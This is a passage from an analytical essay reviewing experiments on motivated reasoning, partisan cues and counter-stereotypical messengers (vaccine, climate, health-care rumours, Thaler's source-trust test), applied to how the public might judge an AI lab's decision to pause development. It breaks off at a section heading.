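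The unexpected pairing also changed two things at once, since a hierarchical individualist saw an ally support the vaccine and an opponent attack it. He may have moved because he trusted the first man or because he distrusted the second. The affinity score cannot separate these explanations because it is a single difference between two distances. This matters for AI companies because, when a lab pauses, a Republican or a Democrat may hear from a surprising ally, but nobody arranges for the other side's spokesman to argue the opposite case at the same time.

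In the unexpected pairing, both groups saw more risk in the vaccine than people who had read nothing, by 0.55 points in each case. The choice of speakers seems to have removed the division that the arguments created, but not the worry. Someone promoting the vaccine might reasonably have preferred the results in the first row of the table to those in the last.

The researchers also did not ask participants what they thought of the professors. They acknowledge that the study does not show how shared values affect credibility, and suggest testing whether people see a like-minded speaker as more knowledgeable or more honest. The 2011 experiment measured what people thought of an expert but not whether he persuaded them, and the vaccine experiment did the reverse. Together they suggest that people judge a speaker by his values and conclusions and then believe him accordingly, but neither experiment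 measured both steps in the same participants.

### The same evidence with a different remedy

News of a pause would probably reach people along with a proposal for what to do next. *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, a working paper by Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, reports an experiment that tested whether the proposal affects how people judge the evidence. Kahan uses this experiment to distinguish politically motivated reasoning from confirmation bias. The researchers recruited 1,500 adults in the United States and 1,500 in England in the summer of 2011, and later removed 171 people who had finished the long questionnaire in less than six minutes.

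Everyone read the same excerpt, which the researchers had put together from two real papers and presented as part of an article in an invented journal called *Nature Science*. According to the excerpt, carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere more slowly than scientists had thought, so the emissions limits then under discussion would not prevent a series of disasters.

Before the excerpt, each person read one of three news stories. In the first, a society of geophysicists responded to the new findings by calling for emission limits even stricter than a UN-approved target. In the second, the same society called for investment in geoengineering instead. The third, a control, was about a town that made property developers guarantee the cost of new traffic lights. Both climate stories said that the geophysicists had no connection with the scientists who did the study, so readers of either story knew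 that independent experts had taken the findings seriously. The excerpt itself recommended no policy.

People then rated how convincing the study was, whether its authors were biased, and whether policymakers could rely on it. Hierarchical individualists rated it 0.17 standard deviations higher after the geoengineering story than after the story about emission limits, while egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 standard deviations lower. These shifts roughly cancelled out, so the average rating barely changed.

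The comparison with the traffic-light story makes the result less encouraging for anyone hoping to reduce polarisation. Each unit towards hierarchy on the value scale lowered a person's rating of the study by 0.54 standard deviations after the emissions story, 0.43 after the traffic-light story and 0.37 after the geoengineering story. Kahan and colleagues describe the polarisation in the last two conditions as comparable. The emissions story seems to have made an existing division worse, and the geoengineering story mainly avoided doing so. Kahan and colleagues reply that real life has no control condition, because people learn about climate science while they are arguing about what to do. That is a fair point about climate change, and probably about AI too.

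The remedy also affected opinions of the study more than opinions about climate change. People who read about geoengineering were slightly more concerned about climate change than those who read about traffic lights, by 0.13 standard deviations. This counts against the fear that a technical fix makes people complacent. But the gap between the two cultural groups over how dangerous climate change is did not vary significantly between stories. The researchers had not expected a single article to shift strong opinions much, and a person can judge one piece of evidence more fairly without changing her conclusion.

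The stories also differed in their pictures. The emissions story showed smokestacks and a group of women from India under a "SAVE THE CLIMATE" banner, while the geoengineering story showed machines removing carbon from the air in a mountain wilderness. The researchers chose these images to strengthen the cultural message, so the effect of the policy alone is unknown. Honest distrust might also explain part of the result. Someone who thinks that scientists who want emission limits are political may doubt a study because those scientists praise it. The study's own authors had proposed no policy, which weakens this explanation but does not rule it out.

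After the emissions story, each unit towards hierarchy lowered ratings of the study by 0.22 standard deviations in England and by 0.82 in the United States. The English and American participants had read the same findings, so how much a scientific finding divides people appears to depend on how politicized the subject already is in their country. This is a reason to expect a lab pause to be less divisive before AI risk becomes a partisan issue than afterwards.

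Because the result is symmetric, a lab that announced its pause together with a plan that hierarchical individualists liked might gain credibility with them but lose about as much with egalitarian communitarians. A plan that egalitarian communitarians liked could have the reverse effect. Neither plan might raise the lab's average credibility, though the lab could still reduce the distance between the two groups.

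### One graph and two messengers

*Countering identity-protective responses to climate change data* (Akin, Hardy and Jamieson, 2020) compared liberals with conservatives instead of comparing cultural groups, and one of its messengers was President Obama, whose political identity was well known. Participants worked through a graph of yearly global temperatures. Some saw only the graph, while others also saw an excerpt in which either a NASA spokesperson or Obama described the same findings.

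Both liberals and conservatives showed identity-protective responses, but these diminished when people looked closely at credible data in a setting that encouraged accuracy rather than partisanship. This fits Kunda's view that people need a plausible case for the conclusion they want. A reader who has just traced a rising line on a temperature graph finds it harder to argue that temperatures are not rising.

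Obama was the leader of a party and not a climate scientist, while a NASA spokesperson represents an agency with technical expertise. If people respond better to NASA, they may therefore be reacting to the absence of a party cue, to the agency's knowledge, or to both. A cleaner test would also include a Republican politician describing the same graph, to see whether liberals became as defensive as conservatives might be with Obama.

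Even so, a lab can choose how to announce a pause. It could do so through its chief executive, who may have a political reputation, or through its technical staff, with test results that outsiders can examine. The second approach resembles the conditions in which Akin and colleagues found less bias. But temperature is unusually easy to graph, and most people have some idea what a rise in it means. A chart of how often a model disobeyed its instructions would need much more explanation, and readers would have to trust whoever supplied it.

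### What follows for a speaker who makes a sacrifice

In all four experiments, the researchers never told participants that a speaker had lost anything, such as a grant or friends, by taking his position. Some participants may have imagined such losses, particularly for a conservative author who supported a vaccine that many conservatives opposed, but the researchers didn't ask. They also didn't compare speakers who had made a sacrifice with speakers who hadn't. Any claim about how group identity affects a signal that involves sacrifice is therefore an inference, because these experiments didn't test it.

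In the 2011 experiment, people decided who counted as an expert partly by what the person concluded. If sceptics judge a company the same way, they may doubt its competence however much its pause costs. These experiments are a weaker basis for predicting how sceptics would judge the company's honesty, because participants didn't have the kind of evidence about honesty that a large sacrifice provides.

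The vaccine experiment suggests that a sacrifice might work best when it comes from a company the audience already sees as sharing its values. But a sacrifice might instead matter most when it comes from an outsider, because a distrusted company has more to gain from proving that it is serious than an ally that already has some credibility. The existing results do not favour either possibility.

Researchers could find out by telling some people that a company had paused at great expense and others that it had paused at no expense, then comparing the effect of the expense in each party. Suppose the expense raises concern about AI by 6 points in one party and 3 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 100 where answers have a standard deviation of 25. The researchers would then need about 8,700 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that 3-point difference, more than eight times as many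 as read the professors' arguments about the vaccine.

Kahan and his co-authors on the vaccine study describe one real speaker who went against his own side. In 2007 Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered the country's first compulsory HPV vaccination programme for schoolgirls. Because he was a southern conservative, observers took the order as a sign that opposition on the right might be weakening. Then it emerged that Merck, which made the only approved vaccine at the time, had contributed to his re-election campaign the year before. There was an uproar, the legislature overturned the order, and Perry withdrew his threat to veto its decision.

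Kahan and colleagues use the case to warn against recruiting unlikely speakers to deliver a message. If people suspect that someone has manipulated a debate, they may sensibly conclude that the promoted position is the weaker one. The researchers recommend finding people with varied values who sincerely hold each position and letting the public hear them all. In their model, speakers equally close to the audience narrowed the gap by 0.33 compared with the expected pairing, about half as much as the unexpected pairing did. This approach also doesn't require anyone to argue for an unexpected position.

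We can't conclude from a single case that the donation caused the defeat, since Texan legislators may have had other objections to the order. But the case does show how quickly people can find another explanation for an apparent sacrifice. Perry seemed to be risking his own voters' support for the sake of public health until people learned about the money from Merck. A lab's pause could also stop looking like a sacrifice if people learned that a government contract depended on it.

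## Experiments and cases in which partisans speak against their own side

The professors in the HPV vaccine study narrowed a cultural divide when they made unexpected arguments, but they were fictional and had no party or career to lose. A real politician who contradicts his own party could lose both, and often seems to gain nothing by it. He also brings unwelcome news to people who see him as one of their own. If group identity always cancelled the effect of a credible source, even he would fail to persuade them. Researchers have mostly studied Republicans who defend health care reform, climate science or vaccines. There is much less evidence about how Democrats respond to unwelcome news from a Democrat.

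### A Republican senator on "death panels"

In August 2009 Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for vice-president the year before, wrote on Facebook that President Obama's health care plan would make sick people stand before a "death panel" of officials. The claim was false. It was based on a provision that would have let Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pay doctors for voluntary conversations about end-of-life care. Within a week 86% of Americans had heard the claim, and in a poll the following July 33% believed it and 22% were unsure.

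In *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2015), Adam Berinsky tested who could best correct the rumour. In May 2010 he recruited 1,701 American adults online and divided them at random into five groups. One group read nothing. Another read a news story containing the rumour. A third read the rumour and then a non-partisan correction citing the American Medical Association and AARP, a lobby group for older people. The last two groups read all of this plus a rebuttal from a politician who had helped to draft the provision. One group's rebuttal came from the Republican senator John Isakson, who called the idea "nuts", and the other's came from the Democratic congressman Earl Blumenauer, who called it "a blatant lie". In a later survey, people judged the two rebuttals equally strong.

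Everyone then said whether the reforms required elderly patients to discuss options including euthanasia with government officials. Of those who had read only the rumour, 45% rejected it. The figure was 57% after the non-partisan correction, 58% with the Republican's rebuttal added and 54% with the Democrat's, so the source of the correction made no clear difference. Berinsky focused on the 55% of participants who had passed two attention checks, because careless readers could easily miss a name at the end of a story. In this group, 46% rejected the rumour after reading it alone, 60% after the non-partisan correction, 69% with the Republican's rebuttal added and 60% with the Democrat's. The difference between the Republican and the Democrat could still be due to chance (p = 0.15).

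*Appendices for Rumors and Health Care Reform* breaks down the results by party for this question and for another about the "death panels" themselves. The table shows the percentage of attentive participants who rejected each rumour.

| Rumour and party | No story | Rumour only | Non-partisan correction | Republican added | Democrat added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia, Republicans | 50 | 25 | 39 | 61 | 49 |
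| Euthanasia, Democrats | 68 | 67 | 68 | 85 | 78 |
| Death panels, Republicans | 24 | 20 | 33 | 44 | 44 |
| Death panels, Democrats | 72 | 70 | 74 | 86 | 67 |

Republicans did not dismiss the correction when it also came from a Democrat, Blumenauer. Among those who read his rebuttal, 49% rejected the euthanasia rumour, compared with 25% of those who read only the rumour, and the gap was just as large on the other question. We can't attribute the whole gap to Blumenauer, because the same story quoted the non-partisan groups, but there is no sign that he weakened their effect.

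Isakson did better than Blumenauer among Republicans on only one of the two questions, and even that advantage is uncertain. With about 67 Republicans in each group, the 12-point difference on euthanasia has a margin of error of roughly 17 points. Isakson's Republican readers were also more likely than Blumenauer's to accept the euthanasia rumour (27% against 19%) and much less likely to be unsure (12% against 32%). Isakson may have helped Republicans make up their minds without always persuading them.

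Democrats responded better to Isakson than to Blumenauer on both questions, though only the difference on death panels is larger than chance would easily produce. Berinsky argues that people can't simply have been following their own leaders, since Democrats had no reason to follow a Republican. They seem to have reasoned that a Republican would not defend Obama's law against the charge unless it was false, which is the usual explanation for why unexpected sources persuade. However, the story told readers that Isakson had co-sponsored a similar proposal in the previous Congress, so he was partly defending his own work.

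In a policy brief, Berinsky (2017) wrote that people across the political spectrum view politicians who speak against their own side as credible. That is a plausible explanation of his results, but in the experiment he asked participants about the rumours and the health care plan, not what they thought of the senator.

Among the experiment's attentive participants, support for Obama's reforms was 42% after the rumour alone, 48% after Isakson's rebuttal and 37% after Blumenauer's. Berinsky calls the last figure a backlash, but the drop from 42% to 37% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31), and there was no drop in the full sample. He notes that the effect did not occur among Republicans, so Republicans defending their identity can't have caused it.

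### How long the correction lasted

About a week later, Berinsky interviewed 699 of the attentive participants again. Among those who had read Isakson's rebuttal, the share rejecting the euthanasia rumour had fallen from 68% to 58%. That was 15 points higher than among those who had read only the rumour (43%), but only one point higher than among those who had read no story (57%). On the death panels question, 58% rejected the rumour whichever of the three corrections they had read, so the speaker's party no longer mattered.

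Berinsky's explanation is that a correction has to repeat the rumour, and people tend to believe what sounds familiar. In a second experiment, with 1,000 people in October 2010, some people who had read the rumour answered quiz questions that quoted it. Of these, 42% rejected the rumour, compared with 54% of those who answered an unrelated question. All the corrections in this experiment came from Isakson. Among people who read the rumour and his correction, 63% rejected the rumour at first and 55% did a month later.

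A lab can explain a pause without repeating a rumour, so it may avoid this problem. A pause also lasts longer than a quotation, and each week of it could bring new coverage. But if that coverage kept repeating a claim that the pause was a publicity stunt, the claim would become familiar too.

Corrections like Isakson's were rare in actual news coverage. Berinsky examined 52 evening news stories about death panels on five networks between 2009 and 2012. Only 10% included a correction from a Republican, compared with 30% that included one from a Democrat and 43% that included one from a journalist.

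### Republican politicians and climate change

Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, ran a similar test on a subject that had divided the parties for longer. They recruited 1,338 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Everyone read an article in which a Republican senator called environmental regulation "alarmist" and the science unsettled. For everyone except a control group, the article ended with a correction from scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians, worded nearly identically in each case.

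The two researchers described the results in an article for The Monkey Cage, *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018). Republicans and independents were most likely to accept the science when Republican politicians presented it. The difference was greatest on whether climate change is a serious problem, where Republican politicians had up to 15% more influence than scientists. Democrats also agreed more with the science after a correction from Republican politicians than after one from Democratic politicians. Democratic politicians still had a slight positive effect overall, so this experiment did not find a general backlash against them either.

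UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change* has the most striking comparison in its title. Only about a fifth of the participants were Republicans, so fewer than 70 of them read each version of the experiment's article, and the size of the difference among them is uncertain. In an earlier pilot study with 970 people, Republicans rated their belief that the climate is changing on a ten-point scale. They averaged 6.4 after reading only the denial, 6.5 after a Democratic correction, 7.2 after a scientific one and 7.6 after a Republican one. Republican politicians clearly did better than no correction, but their advantage over scientists was only 0.4 points, with a margin of error of about 0.9, which is too large to establish that they were more persuasive. The pilot also used real quotations that differed in content, a flaw that Benegal and Scruggs corrected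 in the main study.

They suggest that Republican politicians may persuade because they rarely contradict their party, because doing so could hurt them politically, and because it attracts attention. Republican readers might also trust them simply because they share a party. All four explanations predict the same result among Republicans. The Democrats' answers help to separate them, since shared party membership can't explain why a Democrat would find a Republican more convincing than another Democrat. These answers suggest that surprise can make a speaker more convincing. But Democrats mostly accepted the science already, so it remains unclear whether surprise alone would overcome resistance.

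*The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports less encouraging results on Covid-19, climate change and vaccines. A correction that cited scientific consensus and was backed by politicians from the reader's own party reduced false beliefs no more than an ordinary correction did. Support from the reader's own party therefore does not always make a message more effective, even when the message is unwelcome.

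### Four sources for the same appeal

Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, tested a wider range of speakers. In July 2018 they showed an appeal for cleaner energy to 1,850 people, also recruited through Mechanical Turk. One version described climate change as a threat to the environment and another as a threat to national security. The appeal came from Republican leaders in Congress, Democratic leaders in Congress, military leaders, climate scientists or unnamed "groups".

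The researchers compared each named source with the unnamed one. The table gives their estimates for Republican participants. The first row uses a five-point scale and the others use seven-point scales.

| What Republicans believed | Republican leaders, environment | Republican leaders, security | Democratic leaders, environment | Democratic leaders, security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change threatens the environment | +0.50 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
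| Support for clean-energy laws | +0.51 | +0.18 | +0.07 | +0.20 |
| Scientists agree on the human cause | +0.60 | −0.01 | +0.04 | −0.06 |
| Climate research is politically motivated | −0.12 | −0.96 | +0.59 | −0.50 |
| Human-caused climate change is a hoax | −0.16 | −0.51 | +0.60 | −0.29 |

Republicans found the environmental appeal more convincing when it came from Republican leaders. The security appeal changed their beliefs about the threat much less, but made them less suspicious of climate research. When Democratic leaders made the environmental appeal, Republicans became more suspicious of the research and more inclined to call human-caused climate change a hoax. This looks like only a partial backlash, because their views on the threat and on energy laws hardly changed. Democratic leaders seem to have reduced suspicion when they made the security appeal.

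Each version of the appeal had only about 55 Republican readers. Of the twenty estimates in the table, only the drop of 0.96 is large enough for a conventional 95% confidence interval to exclude zero. Bolsen and colleagues used a looser standard, counting an effect as significant if chance would produce one that large in the same direction less than 10% of the time. They measured seven beliefs for each of two appeals, or fourteen comparisons per speaker. For Republican leaders, five comparisons met this standard, all in the predicted direction, when chance alone would produce one or two. For Democratic leaders, four met it, including one in the opposite direction from backlash, when chance alone would produce about three, counting both directions. The evidence that Republicans listen to their own leaders is therefore better than the evidence that Democratic leaders provoke a backlash among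 them.

Republican leaders had little effect on Democrats' views. On many questions, Democrats' answers were already close to the top of the scale. For example, their average belief that climate change is happening was about 6.5 out of 7. But they rated the threat to national security at only about 3.3 out of 5, and Republican leaders had no clear effect on that rating either. This weakens the idea that a surprising speaker persuades everyone, which Berinsky's results and those of Benegal and Scruggs seemed to support.

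The design also can't show whether group identity reduced an appeal's effect to zero, because everyone read an appeal. If Democratic leaders did no better than unnamed groups, both might have persuaded Republicans a little or not at all. To measure the whole effect, researchers would have needed a control group that read nothing about climate change.

### Two advertising campaigns

Survey participants read a message because someone asked them to, and answer questions about it a few minutes later. Two teams instead bought online advertisements, which people could ignore.

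*Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising* (Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) reports on a month-long campaign that showed videos to conservative voters in two competitive congressional districts, Missouri's second and Georgia's seventh. The videos used messages tailored to conservative values and speakers whom conservatives might trust. In surveys of 1,600 people before and after the campaign, Republicans' understanding of the dangers of climate change rose by several percentage points, and more Republicans accepted that human activity was responsible. According to The Journalist's Resource, the videos also convinced some Democrats, and the researchers cautioned that changes in belief do not always lead to changes in behaviour or support for policies.

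This is useful evidence that people who resist a message can become more receptive in ordinary life. It does not show how much the speakers contributed, because the campaign tailored both the message and the messenger. Videos of Democratic politicians reading the same scripts would have separated the two effects. Surveys before and after a campaign can also pick up the effects of other events in the same month.

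Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, measured behaviour. In October 2021, when Republicans were less likely than Democrats to have had a Covid-19 vaccine, the researchers made a 27-second video from Fox News interviews in which Donald Trump recommended vaccination. They spent about $100,000 showing it to millions of YouTube users in 1,014 randomly chosen counties, then compared official vaccination figures in those counties with figures where the advertisement did not run. Counties shown the advertisement recorded an average of 103 additional vaccinations, or about 104,000 in total, at a cost of less than a dollar each.

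Those figures are only a best estimate. The one-tailed p-value was 0.097, which implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 50 fewer vaccinations per county to 260 more. Even a small true effect could justify such a cheap campaign, but the advertisement may have had no effect. County totals also can't show whether any additional people vaccinated were Republicans.

The experiment's strength is that it measured vaccination, which is harder to dismiss as an expression of loyalty than a survey answer. But Trump was an unusual dissenter, because his administration had funded the vaccines' development, so he could claim credit for them and recommend them without criticising his own record. His appeal may show what a party leader can achieve by changing the party's cue, rather than what a less powerful member can achieve by defying it.

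### What happens to the dissenter

A speaker can persuade an audience and still lose standing with it. Reclassification, in which the audience stops counting the speaker as one of its own, is therefore a separate outcome from persuasion. For decades, social psychologists have studied how groups react to members who break with them.

Marques, Yzerbyt and Leyens (1988) named one such reaction in *The "Black Sheep Effect"*. They asked Belgian students to judge likeable and unlikeable people who were either Belgian or North African. The students rated likeable Belgians above likeable North Africans, as people who favour their own group would, but rated unlikeable Belgians below unlikeable North Africans. Marques and his colleagues argued that a bad member threatens the group's image in a way that a bad outsider does not, and that people protect the group by condemning that member.

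Being unlikeable is not the same as dissenting. The psychologist Matthew Hornsey and his colleagues studied criticism more directly, and their results at first seem to point the other way. In *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002) showed Australians criticism of Australians from either a fellow Australian or a foreigner. Participants took the criticism better from the Australian and thought his motives were more constructive.

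Insiders' greater knowledge of the group does not seem to explain this advantage. In *Criticizing groups from the inside and the outside*, Hornsey and Imani (2004) included foreign critics who had lived in Australia, and Australians resisted them as much as they resisted foreigners with no experience of the country. In related work, Hornsey and other colleagues found that Australians also resisted Australian critics more if those critics seemed to have little attachment to Australia.

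These findings suggest how the insider's advantage and the black sheep effect can both be real. People tolerate a critic who seems to want the group to do well, but turn on one who seems to be damaging it. Party members may at first see a politician who breaks with them as a critic who cares about the party, and later as a traitor, especially if the other party begins to quote him.

Hopkins and Noel (2022), in *Trump and the Shifting Meaning of "Conservative"*, found signs of reclassification in American politics. They showed political activists pairs of politicians, asked which was more conservative, and combined the answers into a scale. Activists judged Republican critics of Trump to be less conservative than their voting records suggested. The study was observational, so criticism of Trump may not be the whole explanation. Activists may also know more about a senator's public quarrels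 than about his votes. Even so, the results suggest that a public break with a leader can change how people describe a politician's general beliefs, including on subjects unrelated to the quarrel.

Reclassification matters for persuasion because a speaker is surprising only while the audience thinks he is loyal. In an invented example, a voter thinks there is a 30% chance that a loyal senator would accuse his party's leader of breaking the law if the leader had done so, and a 3% chance if he had not. The likelihood ratio is 10, so an accusation raises her belief in the leader's guilt from 20% to about 71%. Later she sees the senator as an opponent, and thinks there is a 90% chance he would make the accusation if it were true and a 75% chance if it were false. The ratio is now 1.2, so the same accusation would raise her belief from 20% to only about 23%.

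### Bob Inglis and Liz Cheney

Bob Inglis, a Republican, represented a conservative South Carolina district in Congress. In The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change* (2021), he said he had been "ignorant" about the climate when he first arrived there. All he knew was that Al Gore, a Democrat, wanted action, "and that was the end of the inquiry for me". He was describing the effect of a party cue. Inglis later changed his mind, called for action on climate change, and lost the 2010 Republican primary by about 71% to 29%. He has since tried to persuade other Republicans.

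The Monkey Cage article cites his defeat as an example of how taking such a position can hurt a politician. Climate change was probably not the only reason he lost. He had also voted for the unpopular bank rescue of 2008, which gave his opponents another reason to think he no longer belonged with them, and he ran for re-election in a year when many Republican voters were turning against incumbents.

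Liz Cheney of Wyoming was the third-ranking Republican in the House of Representatives when she voted in January 2021 to impeach Trump over the attack on the Capitol. She also continued to reject his claim that he had won the 2020 election. House Republicans removed her from the leadership that May and replaced her with Elise Stefanik. FiveThirtyEight calculated that Cheney had voted in line with Trump's position about 93% of the time during his presidency, compared with about 78% for Stefanik, which suggests that voting records were not the party's main concern. In November 2021 the Wyoming Republican Party reclassified Cheney as an outsider by voting to stop recognising her as a Republican. She lost her primary the following year by more than 35 points.

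Democrats punish dissenters too. The Arizona Democratic Party censured Senator Kyrsten Sinema in January 2022 after she refused to support weakening the Senate's filibuster rule to let her party pass voting-rights bills. She left the party at the end of that year.

Primary voters are choosing a representative, and they are usually a small and committed part of a party's supporters, so a defeat like Cheney's doesn't prove that her audience rejected her message. A Republican in Wyoming could have voted against her because they thought she was dishonest, or could have believed everything she said about the election and still wanted someone who would spend less time fighting Trump. Only surveys of what people believed before and after they heard her could distinguish between these reasons.

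Punishing dissent can make it more persuasive. If Republicans who accept climate science or Democrats who oppose their party on voting rules can expect to lose their seats, people who judge speakers by the risks they take have more reason to think the next dissenter is sincere. But fewer politicians will then be willing to speak, which may be part of the reason so few Republicans appeared in the news stories that Berinsky counted.

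### Why a company is in a different position

Republicans already saw Isakson, Trump and the Republican leaders in the climate experiments as members of their own group before any of them said anything unexpected. Few voters think of an AI lab as a fellow Republican or Democrat, even if it has executives, employees and investors from both parties. A lab that pauses goes against its commercial interest, but not against a political group it belongs to.

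Politicians who dissent usually defy their group and risk their careers at the same time, so the experiments can't show how persuasive a speaker would be if he acted against his own interest without defying his group. The nearest example is the Democrats who believed Isakson, because to them he was an outsider with no apparent reason to defend Obama's law. But he was telling them that their own president's reforms were not sinister, whereas a lab would need to persuade people who did not want to hear that AI is dangerous. None of these experiments tested whether an outsider who was visibly making a sacrifice could persuade such an audience.

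The military leaders in the experiment by Bolsen and colleagues are the closest example of a respected outsider, though they were not making a sacrifice. When they described climate change as a threat to national security, Republicans rated that threat 0.47 points higher on a five-point scale than when unnamed groups did, and Democrats rated it 0.28 points higher. When the leaders described it as a threat to the environment, Republicans became more inclined to call human-caused climate change a hoax, by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, though with a wide margin of error. Perhaps people trust outsiders more on their own subject. If so, a lab might be trusted more when it described what its tests had found than when it went on to recommend a law.

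Hornsey and Imani's results suggest that expertise would not be enough if people took a lab's warning as criticism of their side. Foreign critics were no more welcome if they had lived in Australia, and knowing more than anyone else about AI might likewise not help a lab whose audience doubted its motives. However, voters may dislike or distrust a company, but they can't feel betrayed by it in quite the way they can by a politician they helped to elect, so the black sheep effect should be weaker for a lab than for Inglis and Cheney.

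An outsider's ability to persuade depends largely on whether people already associate it with a party. In a 2009 poll that Berinsky cites, 68% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in the American Medical Association to recommend the right thing on health care. For AARP, the figures were 69% and 43%. Both organisations are formally non-partisan, and Berinsky used them together as his non-partisan source, but Republicans did not see them as equally neutral. A lab in the medical association's position would get a hearing from both parties from the start. A lab that one party trusted much less, as with AARP, would have to win that party over before its pause could persuade many of its members.

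A lab could also ask politicians for help. Republicans who support limits on AI could speak to Republicans, as Isakson did, and Democrats could speak to Democrats. The lab would make the sacrifice by pausing, and the politician would share a party identity with the voters. No experiment described here divides the two roles this way, and voters would have to believe both the lab and the politician instead of just one of them. If the politician had taken campaign money from the lab, as Rick Perry had from Merck, voters would have an easy reason to doubt both.

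## Tests of whether the bias is motivated or reasonable distrust

A Republican who grows more suspicious when Democratic leaders appeal for cleaner energy may be protecting his group's beliefs, or years of listening to those leaders may have convinced him that they exaggerate. Either explanation could also apply to a Democrat who doubts a Republican's case for a tax cut. Both explanations predict the same survey answers, which social scientists call an identification problem.

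Many researchers had concluded that people reject climate science because it contradicts what they want to believe. In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019), the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued that researchers would see the same results if people wanted to be right but disagreed about which evidence was credible. For example, a farmer may trust forty years of his own rainfall records more than a computer model, while a teacher may trust the model more. A new report based on the model will then change the teacher's beliefs more than the farmer's, even if neither of them wants a particular answer to be true.

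### Why a common kind of experiment is ambiguous

Random assignment alone does not show whether a bias is motivated or reasonable distrust. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) criticises two common designs. In "outcome switching", everyone reads about a study with the same methods, but researchers vary whether its conclusion suits the reader's politics. In "party cues", everyone reads the same information, but researchers vary which party endorses it. Both designs change what a reader has good reason to believe as well as what she wants to believe.

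An invented example shows how this can happen with outcome switching. A reader is 80% sure that banning handguns reduces crime. She assumes that half of all studies are sound and reach the right answer 90% of the time, and that the other half are sloppy and reach it only 50% of the time. She therefore expects a sound study to report that bans work with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a sloppy one to do so with probability 0.5. By Bayes' theorem, if a study reports that bans work, her confidence that it is sound should rise from 50% to about 60%. If the same study reports that bans fail, her confidence should fall to about 34%.

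Someone who is 80% sure that bans fail should do the reverse. An experiment on these two people would find that each rated identical methods about 25 points higher when the conclusion suited their side, although neither was defending anything. Kahan and two co-authors used this structure in a 2011 experiment that attributed opposite conclusions to the same expert, so its results alone cannot show why participants doubted him.

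Party cues raise a similar difficulty, because a voter who has usually agreed with her party can reasonably expect to agree with it again.

Researchers can ask participants beforehand what they believe about the subject and then adjust for the answers. This helps, but the researchers would also need to know what each participant thinks of the source, the methods and the people who chose to publicise the result. A better solution is to design a message from which an unbiased person would learn nothing, so that any reaction to it indicates bias.

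### A message with nothing to learn from it

Thaler designed such a message by comparing each participant's guess with the right answer. In June 2018 he recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk and asked them about nine political topics, including crime, refugees, gun laws and racial discrimination. His main analysis covers 897 people who preferred one party to the other, 627 the Democrats and 270 the Republicans. The experiment had three steps.

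1. Participants guessed a number. One question told them that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, just before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the figure in 2016. They had to give their median, the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low.
2. A message then told them that the answer was greater than their guess, or that it was less. It came from one of two sources, chosen at random. "True News" always told the truth and "Fake News" never did, but participants did not know which one had sent the message.
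3. They estimated the chance that the message had come from True News, from 0 to 10 out of 10.

Accurate guesses and estimates both raised a participant's chance of winning a $10 bonus, so anyone who skewed an answer to make a party look better reduced their expected winnings.

Suppose a participant guesses 60 and has said that the answer is equally likely to be above or below 60. She then receives a message that the answer is greater than 60. True News would send this message if the answer were above 60, and Fake News would send it if the answer were below 60. She gives each case a probability of one half, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the message should not change how likely she thinks it is that the source is True News.

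This reasoning applies equally to a Republican who guesses 80 and a Democrat who guesses 45. Each person's guess already reflects everything he believes about Obama, the police and official statistics, so those beliefs give him no further reason to trust one message more than the other. The sources also have no history or politics for anyone to distrust. The design therefore rules out two explanations that would make the bias reasonable, different prior beliefs and different trusted sources.

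Participants still put more trust in messages that suited their party. On average, they thought a welcome message was 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than an unwelcome one. The standard error was 0.6 points, so the true gap is probably between about 8 and 10. Thaler found a clear gap on eight of the nine topics, and he confirmed the main results a year later in a replication whose hypotheses he had published in advance.

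Thaler also asked neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. Participants rated welcome political messages 3.7 points higher than messages on these neutral questions, and unwelcome ones 4.8 points lower. The gap was larger among stronger partisans. His estimates imply a gap of about 4 points for someone who likes the two parties equally and about 14 for someone who gives one party the highest possible rating and the other the lowest.

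Half of the participants then guessed the answer again. They were more likely to follow a message that suited their party, but this difference almost disappeared once Thaler accounted for how much they trusted each message. They seem to have judged the source first and then changed their beliefs based on that judgment. The experiments on experts and vaccines had each measured only one of these steps.

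On political topics, but not on neutral questions, participants also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News, even though they could not tell the two apart. This may be because people's mistakes reflect their wishes. If a Republican's dislike of Obama has led him to guess too high, he would rather hear the false message that the answer is even higher than the true message that it is lower.

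### Whether the test rules out everything else

Thaler considered several other explanations for the gap. Some participants may not understand what a median is and may give their average estimate instead. That would matter if they thought extreme values were more likely on one side of their guess, but he found similar results when the guess was exactly halfway between the participant's own upper and lower bounds. Others may have answered to show support for their party, but they could have done that with their first guess and would have had no reason to move further in the same direction with their second.

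It is harder to rule out that people guess hastily, then think again when they see the second screen and remember more facts that favour their side. Participants spent almost the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages, 14.6 and 14.8 seconds on average. This is slight evidence against the explanation, but it does not show what they were thinking about. Thaler also points out that the explanation overlaps with motivated reasoning, since the message would prompt people to think of what they want to be true.

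The experiment is therefore good evidence that some of the bias is motivated rather than reasonable distrust, but it does not show what the motive was. People may have wanted to keep their beliefs in line with those of other Republicans or Democrats, as Kahan's theory holds, or to have been right all along. The gap was larger among strong partisans, so party loyalty is probably part of the motive, although strong partisans may also care more about being right about politics.

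### How far a bias of this size would weaken a pause

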